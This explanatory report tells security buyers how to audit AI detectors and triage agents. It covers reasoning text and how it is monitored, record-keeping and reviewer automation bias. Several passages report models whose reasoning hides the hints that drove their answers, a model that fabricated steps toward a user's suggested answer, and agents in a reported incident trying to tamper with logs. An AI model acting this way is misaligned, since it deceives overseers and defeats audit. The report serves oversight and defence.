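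A model's type does not determine whether people can read it. Trustee's full tree for the random forest had 899 nodes, far too many for anyone to follow. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that developers can design readable models by hand for data as complex as network traffic, so they try to explain opaque ones instead.

### Auditing results instead of reasons

In the Help Net Security interview *You can’t audit how AI thinks*, Wade Bicknell, head of IT security and operations at CFA Institute, argues instead that organisations should continuously check an AI system's results and their effects, because they often cannot establish how it reached a decision. He would still ask for documentation of the model and its data. A guide for CISOs from the training organisation SANS goes further, advising them to insist that vendors disclose how a system works and why it makes its decisions.

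In the Trustee cases, poor results on 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks and about 12 hours of campus traffic finally discredited the detectors, and the researchers didn't need an explanation to see those failures. But the developers had also tested their detectors, and got nearly perfect scores. Testing works only if the test data differs from the training data in the right way, and the tree helped the researchers decide what to change.

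A detector's past precision is also of limited help with an individual alert. An analyst can use it to estimate how often such alerts are right, but not to decide what to check in this one.

### What each approach offers the buyer of a closed product

A buyer can try to build a surrogate without seeing inside the product, because Trustee needs only inputs and the matching outputs. A security team could collect a few months of the detector's verdicts, describe each connection by features the team understands, and train a small decision tree to predict them. If the tree depends mostly on one subnet or one hour of the night, the team should find out why. Low fidelity, meaning that the tree often disagrees with the detector, would be inconclusive, since the product may use information the team does not have.

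Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, tried a related approach on driving images. They trained a readable network to stand in for a closed one, looked for shortcuts in it, and then checked whether the closed network responded to them too. Buyers should also run that check on the closed network, because the stand-in may have weaknesses that the closed network doesn't share.

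Rudin's argument is most useful before the purchase, since a customer cannot make a closed product readable afterwards. As with triage agents, the team can compare the product with a short decision tree or a few rules built from its own past alerts. If the product does no better, the readable version has the advantage of being easier to question and correct. If it catches brute-force attacks that the rules miss, the buyer knows what it gains by accepting a less readable detector.

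Testing the detector's results needs the least cooperation from the vendor. The team, or a specialist it hires, can repeat a known attack in an isolated copy of part of the network, changing details that should not matter, such as the time of day, which computer attacks, what operating system that computer runs, and whether it closes the connection. The team should also run harmless activity from the attacking computer. If the detector flags the computer whatever it does, it has probably learned to recognize something other than the attack.

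### What a leader could have asked

A security leader could ask what the detector caught on a network that wasn't part of its training, and which clues it relied on there.

A good answer describes the network and gives the number of attacks of each type, how many the detector missed, and how many false alarms it raised. It names the main clues and explains why a real attacker would produce them. The vendor should also report what happened when it removed a doubtful clue and retrained the detector, and when it repeated an attack with different equipment. If the vendor used a surrogate, it should give the surrogate's fidelity on the detector's alerts as well as overall.

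A vendor could truthfully have said that nPrintML scored 99.9 per cent on a standard dataset, yet it recognised none of the campus's denial-of-service traffic. Supplying a SHAP chart with every alert is only a partial answer, because the chart can accurately report a bad reason and may not help analysts make better decisions. Using a decision tree is also only a partial answer until somebody on the customer's side has read the tree. A vendor may have good reason to withhold the clues its detector uses, since disclosing them could help attackers, but it can still let the customer run the test.

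## Language models that misreport their own reasoning

Unlike an intrusion detector, a language model can respond when an analyst asks why it made a decision, such as closing an alert. Its explanation is usually clear and sensible, but it is generated text like any other answer, because the model has no log of its earlier computation to look up.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary from run to run. An explanation collected the morning after an incident may therefore not describe the run that closed the alert.

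Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because it comes before the answer, people easily mistake it for a record of how the model reached that answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 treated the text as a way to interpret the model. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

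### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The Anthropic researchers traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method. One part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

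The model's answer was correct and the method it described does work, so checking either one would not have revealed that the model had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal numbers until its answers improved.

In another example, more worrying for an investigator, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The trace showed that the model divided 4 by 5 and then presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached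 the right answer whatever the user suggested. An agent might likewise work backwards from an analyst's remark that an alert is "probably the backup job".

### How researchers trace a computation

A model's individual components are hard to interpret because each tends to do several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a version of the model in which 30 million "features" replace many of these components. A feature often becomes active for one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The tracing then has three steps.

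1. The researchers give the model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and record which features become active.
2. They calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the answer, then draw a diagram of the strongest links. Here, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".
3. They test the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

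The third step is necessary because the substitute is only an approximation, like the decision trees that researchers use to explain intrusion detectors.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the examples they published are the successes. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a diagram, plus more time to confirm what it shows. These estimates date from March 2025 and the tools may have improved since, but customers of a closed model can't use them without access to its internals. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work for general readers, says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

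### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test whether reasoning text is faithful without looking inside the model. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats the experiment on other models.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
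2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say D. The hint might be a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Count the hint as having influenced the model only if the answer changes to D.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The two versions of the question differ only in the hint, so a switch to the hinted option suggests that the model used the hint. A single switch is weak evidence because answers sometimes vary anyway. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. After the hint is added, it switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the other two options twice. If the hint had no effect, the model should switch to the hinted option about as often as to each of the others. About two of the 30 switches are therefore probably due to chance and the other 28 to the hint. This calculation doesn't rely on the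 model's stated reasons, so researchers can use the result to check them.

Young reports that in the Anthropic experiment, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, detailed explanation is not a sign of honesty. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

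### Why the percentages vary so much

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. Young used two methods to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any text containing certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

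| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
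| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The judging method matters because a chain of thought can mention the professor in the hint and then give unrelated reasons for the answer, which would pass a keyword check but not Claude's test. By Claude's judgment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judging was looser and the model may have changed in the meantime. A buyer should therefore not treat these percentages as fixed properties of a model.

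According to Claude, models were least likely to acknowledge an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. A triage agent often receives both, for instance when an alert comes with a previous verdict or a senior analyst's note.

What an investigator finds also depends on which text they read. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A product that saves only the final answer may discard the most useful text.

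*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, the provider's summary of that text, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the computation can lose information. For example, a summary might leave out the model's doubts and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If a vendor promises to show "the model's reasoning", the customer should ask which of these four the vendor will show.

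Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justifies each differently. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

### When reasoning text is useful

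*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought may be incomplete rather than false when it omits a hint, since any short account of a vast calculation must leave things out. This is a reasonable defence of the text as a partial explanation. But the omitted influence is often the one an investigator is looking for, so an incomplete account can mislead her as badly as a false one.

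A better reason to keep reasoning text is that models sometimes need it to solve a problem. Few people can multiply two five-digit numbers without writing anything down, and their notes show what they did. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether the same is true of language models. METR gave a model clues to the answers of maths problems it had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. If the model now got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

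Some of the clues were puzzles that the models could not solve without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of solving it. This standard is looser than Young's, because reasoning could pass without any mention that the model was using a clue. METR had also written an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

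METR then gave the problem, the reasoning and the answer to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it to judge whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that had, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that had not. It did almost as well on easy clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about one flag in five would be right, but there might still be few enough flags for people to check.

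Newer models show a similar pattern. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models from six families. When given easy hints, models chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer without a hint. With hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. The models may have been unable or unwilling to use the harder hints, and the experiment cannot show which.

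Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing out steps, but most of the other models could not. As models improve, they may therefore need to write down less of their work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues in its title that monitoring is not guaranteed to work even when a model needs the written steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring the model's chain of thought is less dependable than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors need other methods as well.

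A model probably needs written steps to reconstruct a long intrusion, but it doesn't need them to close an alert because a colleague called it harmless. Its reasoning text may therefore be least reliable for the quick decisions that a triage agent makes most often.

### Can a reader spot a bad explanation?

A model's explanations of its answers can contain real information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict its answers to slightly altered questions. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions, predictions improved by 11 to 37 per cent on a normalised scale. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, and an analyst could not identify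 which ones from this result.

Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to check other models' analyses of possible security flaws in program code. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury gave the right verdict on only 42 per cent of one model's analyses, whereas labelling them all "correct" would have been right 53 per cent of the time. Across the three models whose analyses it checked, the jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

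In one case, a model claimed that an attacker could make a program write past the end of its reserved memory. The C programming language marks the end of a piece of text with a null character, and the model argued that extra null characters inside the text would make the program underestimate its length and reserve too little space. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it, so they would not copy the rest. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. The model's reasoning would have been wrong even if the model had reported it faithfully.

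Vendors may have little evidence to offer about faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

### Records an agent should leave

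An investigator can use a model's explanation to decide where to look, but to establish what happened, she needs records that the surrounding software made at the time.

| Record | What it establishes | How to check it without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Which system made the decision | Compare them with the approved configuration |
| Each query, with its data source and time range | Where the agent searched | Run the query again |
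| The records each query returned, or an empty result | What evidence the agent received | Compare them with the original logs |
| Each tool action, with its time and the account used | What the agent changed | Check the logs of the affected system |

Suppose an agent closes an alert and explains that it "reviewed the login records and found nothing unusual". The query log shows that it searched records from 14:00 to 15:00, but the suspicious login was at 02:14. The investigator can conclude that the search could not have supported the closure, regardless of the model's explanation.

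The software should save these records automatically, because an agent asked to report its own activity may invent entries. It should also store them where the agent cannot change them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. An organisation that has not saved those details may be unable to reconstruct them.

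Logs record what evidence an agent received, but not which part of it determined the decision. To investigate that, the team can borrow the design of the hint experiment and rerun the alert with and without the suspected influence, using the same model version in an isolated copy of the environment. If the agent closes the alert in nine of ten runs with a senior analyst's note and two of ten without it, the note probably matters, because a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 100 if the note had no effect. The reruns show how the agent tends to behave, but they cannot prove what happened in the original run.

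Saved queries and results may contain passwords or personal data, so they need the same protection as the original logs. The reasoning text is also worth saving if the team labels it as the model's account and keeps it separate from the records.

### What a leader could have asked

A security leader could pick an alert that an agent closed last month and see what the team can find out about that decision without asking the agent.

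The team should be able to produce records of the model version, the instructions, every search and result, and every action the agent took. Someone who did not work on the case should then be able to repeat the searches and judge whether the results justified closing the alert. If some of the data has expired or the provider has retired the model, the team should know what it can no longer check. It should also be able to show that the agent's account has no permission to edit or delete the records.

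It isn't enough for an agent to explain every decision, because the explanation may leave out what mattered or describe a search that never took place. Saving the full chain of thought helps in part, since the text may point an investigator to the right log, but she still has to read the log itself.

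## Whether human reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Vendors and managers often answer worries about an AI system's errors by saying that a person checks its output. That person may repeat the agent's searches and read the logs, or just glance at a sensible explanation and approve it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine did not flag. A reviewer who approves a wrongly closed alert can make both errors.

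### Security analysts with a phishing agent

The strongest evidence from security work is a randomised trial Microsoft ran on its own product, an agent that judges emails staff have reported as suspicious and gives a short reason for each verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts from outside the company each judged 25 such emails.

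The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. To make it look as if the agent had cleared a malicious email, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the agent's explanation of a real Microsoft 365 message.

Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. One group of 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they saw. A control group of 52 worked without the agent.

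| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged wrongly with the agent | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |

About 26 of the 56 analysts who used the agent missed the malicious email that it wrongly cleared, compared with about nine of the 52 who worked without it. The analysts relied on the agent mainly when it labelled an email safe. Its "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference to their answers, which suggests that they did not approve everything.

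Some of the gap may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent saw the flagged emails first, so the wrongly cleared one was always among the last 20, whereas the control group saw its emails in random order. A third group of 59 had the agent's order but did not know about the agent. Its results could have separated the effect of the order from that of the agent, but Bono reports results on the planted errors only for the other two groups. The analysts were also new to the agent, and their pay depended partly on speed. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial independently. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) criticizes the same lack of independent replication in an earlier Microsoft trial, in which 149 novices used a security assistant.

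### What the review was worth

Trusting the agent also reduced false alarms. Among the 20 emails that the agent cleared, analysts who saw its verdicts raised about 2.7 false alarms each, against 6.7 for the control group. They avoided about 14 false alarms for every additional malicious email they missed. The trial awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, so trusting the agent's clearances earned more points. At the costs used earlier for triage agents, $25 for a false alarm and $10,000 for a missed attack, it would have saved about $350 in false alarms for every $10,000 lost to an additional missed attack.

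Bono instead concludes from the same figures that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they tend to agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product closes those emails without review. Bono reports that analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent catches only 80 per cent of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and there are more malicious emails in the queue, the figure falls to 3.1 times.

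The time saved comes with missed malicious emails. If the agent catches 80 per cent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, the company finds about 70 per cent. If analysts also read the emails the agent cleared and catch 54 per cent of the malicious ones among them, the company finds about 81 per cent, roughly the same as the control group. This extra review misses nearly half of the malicious emails the agent cleared but still adds 11 percentage points. If the agent caught 98 per cent, the same review would add only about one point.

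### Doctors given wrong advice

A phishing email is simpler to judge than many security alerts. In August 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues were still calling for an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts with and without a language model (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*). The best trials of harder judgements come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

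Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent. The flawed set included three cases with good advice, so the drop on the cases with bad advice was probably about twice the 11.6-point gap, or 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the advice, so the drop might have been larger if all of them had.

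The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy below it.

Giving the review to senior staff helps, but they can still miss many mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per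 cent. Security analysts may come to trust a triage agent in the same way if it does well in its first month.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker when specialists did their usual kind of work. That is a good reason to distrust experiments such as those where online workers predict whether criminals will reoffend. But the phishing analysts and the radiologists were specialists doing familiar tasks, and they still followed a lot of wrong advice.

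### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 per cent concerned commands, usually what a command found on a computer would do. Requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, made up 22 per cent, and 11 per cent of the questions concerned scripts and other code. Most conversations were two or three questions long.

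Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the important decisions themselves. *AI cybersecurity study*, by the Australian research agency CSIRO, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. However, the set-up made it hard to delegate decisions to the model, because GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems and the analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. A current triage agent can search the logs itself and will give a verdict.

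The study also did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right, so it cannot show how often analysts caught a wrong one. An explanation can determine an analyst's decision even if nobody calls it a recommendation. If the model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance and the analyst then closes the alert, the analyst has relied on the model to judge whether the command was harmful.

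Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance highest of the five risks they were asked about, ahead of hallucination and drift. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager expected checking to fade gradually because the tool works well, with people skipping one review and then another until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Some also thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem because junior analysts benefit most from its help. These are opinions, mostly from people interested enough in language models to volunteer, but the phishing trial gives some reason to take them seriously.

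### Whether explanations help

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so an explanation may not help a reviewer reject a bad answer. But according to the later paper *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

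In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three received GPT-4's advice in different forms.

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses the radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
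| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring about 12 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped these radiologists spot errors, but the last column gives little support for this, since they accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as the group that saw almost no explanation. Some of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms, found no significant effect.

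The list of five diagnoses is more clearly a bad idea. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people feel somebody has already considered every possibility. A triage agent that lists five harmless explanations for an alert might have the same effect.

GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the radiologist groups. Reviewers can therefore make a system's results worse by overruling correct answers, and a company should count those cases too.

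An explanation is useful to a security team when someone can check it quickly. A reviewer can verify "Approved backup, change request 4471" in a minute. A paragraph about why the traffic resembles a backup takes much longer to check, and it may not describe how the agent reached its decision.

### Checking one decision in five

Suppose an AI system makes 600 decisions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours. A team with 10 hours a day can properly check 120, or one in five. To cover all 600, it would have to cut each check to one minute.

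If the team picks its 120 at random and catches 54 per cent of the wrong closures it reviews, the same rate as the phishing analysts, it will catch about 11 per cent of all wrong closures. The other 89 per cent will go uncaught, even though a manager could truthfully say that people review the system's decisions every day.

The team can catch more mistakes by choosing which alerts to review. If the system escalates 60 alerts and closes 540, analysts will investigate the escalated ones anyway, so the review time should go mainly to the closures. Perhaps 100 of these carry more risk, because they involve the payroll server or an administrator's account, or because the agent's searches found nothing. The team could check 60 of those 100, 50 of the other 440, and 10 planted cases with known answers. A program should draw the alerts at random within each group, since people who choose their own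 will probably favour the quick ones.

After 20 working days, the results might look like this.

| | Closures | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 2,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 40 |
| Other | 8,800 | 1,000 | 3 | 26 |
| All | 10,800 | 2,200 | 27 | about 66 |

The team has to estimate the errors in each group separately. It found errors in 27 of the 2,200 closures it checked, and applying that share to all 10,800 would give 133, twice as many, because it deliberately checked a larger share of the closures where errors were most common. The estimate of 26 errors among ordinary closures is also very uncertain. It is based on only three errors found, and the true number could be anywhere from about five to nearly 80. The team still needs that random sample of ordinary closures, because it has no other way to find out if its idea of "higher risk" is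 wrong.

### Planting cases with known answers

The estimate of 66 assumes that reviewers recognised every wrong closure they saw. Planted cases measure the share they actually recognise. If they caught 120 of the month's 200 planted cases, or 60 per cent, the better estimate is 66 ÷ 0.6, or about 110 wrong closures.

A security team can build such cases much as Bono did, by taking a past alert that turned out to be a real attack, changing the agent's decision to "closed", and attaching the explanation from a genuine closure of the same type of alert. The explanation must not obviously contradict the logs, or the case will be too easy. The team should also change names and dates so that no reviewer remembers the incident. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of planted cases and be ready to step in before a reviewer isolates a real server because of one.

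Writing 200 cases a month would be a lot of work, but the team can show the same 20 to all ten reviewers, though the result then depends more on which 20 it chose. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because people who expect a mistake every few minutes will probably look harder than usual.

The team can measure automation bias by showing some reviewers a planted case with the agent's verdict and others the same case without it. The figures of 46 and 17 per cent in the phishing trial came from this comparison. The method is less useful for judging individual reviewers, because one who catches six of ten planted cases might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

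### Deciding first, and other remedies

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer. If each check took eight minutes instead of five, the team with 10 hours could do 75 a day instead of 120. Reviewers may also stick to their first answer even when the AI is right. Singh and colleagues mention this risk, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors very little once they had formed a view.

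People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, but it divides the 38 by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. Experts therefore gave in to wrong advice more often than that figure suggests. Time pressure did not make them give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

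When a team reviews closed alerts, it has to mix in some escalated ones. Otherwise, hiding the agent's verdict achieves nothing, because the reviewer already knows that the agent closed every alert in the queue.

Another trial tested a warning signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. General accuracy figures were not enough in the phishing trial, where analysts knew that one clearance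 in 20 was wrong. The traffic light can also be wrong, because different models can make the same mistake, as when five models all invented the same 104 package names. A green light beside a wrong answer might make a reviewer even less careful.

A cheaper change is to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve a closure with one click but must write a paragraph to reopen it, the company is encouraging approval. It could instead ask for one line either way, naming the log record that supports the decision. Each check would then take longer, so the team would complete fewer.

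### What a leader could have asked

If told that a person checks the model's output, a security leader could ask how many wrong answers were deliberately given to the reviewers last month and how many they caught.

A team that can answer will have both numbers and can describe how it made the cases and whether the reviewers could have recognised them. It should also know what share of closures people checked, how it chose them, and how long each check took. A catch rate of 60 per cent may be acceptable, provided the team includes it in its estimate of missed attacks and keeps the agent away from alerts where a miss would do serious damage.

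Analysts who agree with the agent 98 per cent of the time may not be catching its mistakes, because inattentive reviewers would produce the same figure. Having an analyst approve every decision is a useful check only if the analysts have enough hours to review them all. Experienced reviewers and training in AI are both worth having, but the very experienced radiologists and the trained physicians still followed wrong advice, so neither replaces counting how many of the model's mistakes reviewers catch.

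## What law and official guidance require of an explanation

If an AI system locks a customer out of her account or marks an employee as a likely data thief, that person may have a legal right to an explanation. When a reviewer wrongly approves a decision about a server, the team can usually correct it without telling anyone outside. European Union law provides the clearest right to an explanation. In the United States, voluntary guidance from NIST and the bank supervisors covers testing and documenting AI systems.

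### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically and rated her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for certain automated decisions. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

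The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information also seemed to contradict the outcome. It showed that CK had very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to afford €10 a month.

That ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what she should receive: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said CK should also get a list of other scores calculated by the same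 rule over about a year, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, what the GDPR requires.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her personal data the company used. A complicated method does not excuse the company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not use either to understand or challenge the decision.

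The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if a scoring company requires 60 points and gives an applicant 52, it might only need to explain how far different data would have changed that score.

| Explanation | What the applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| "We gave your age, sex and address equal weight." | Very little, since it does not account for the refusal |
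| A formula with 40 weighted factors | Very little, unless she hires an expert |
| "We used your address and payment history. Without the missed payment in March, you would have scored 63 and passed." | Check whether she missed the payment, and contest the refusal if she did not |

The company can check the last explanation by running the model again without the missed payment. This also works for an opaque model, but changing one fact at a time can miss a clue if another clue can take its place, as happened with some of the intrusion detectors. If a language model produced the score, the company should rerun the model several times with the changed fact instead of asking it what would have happened.

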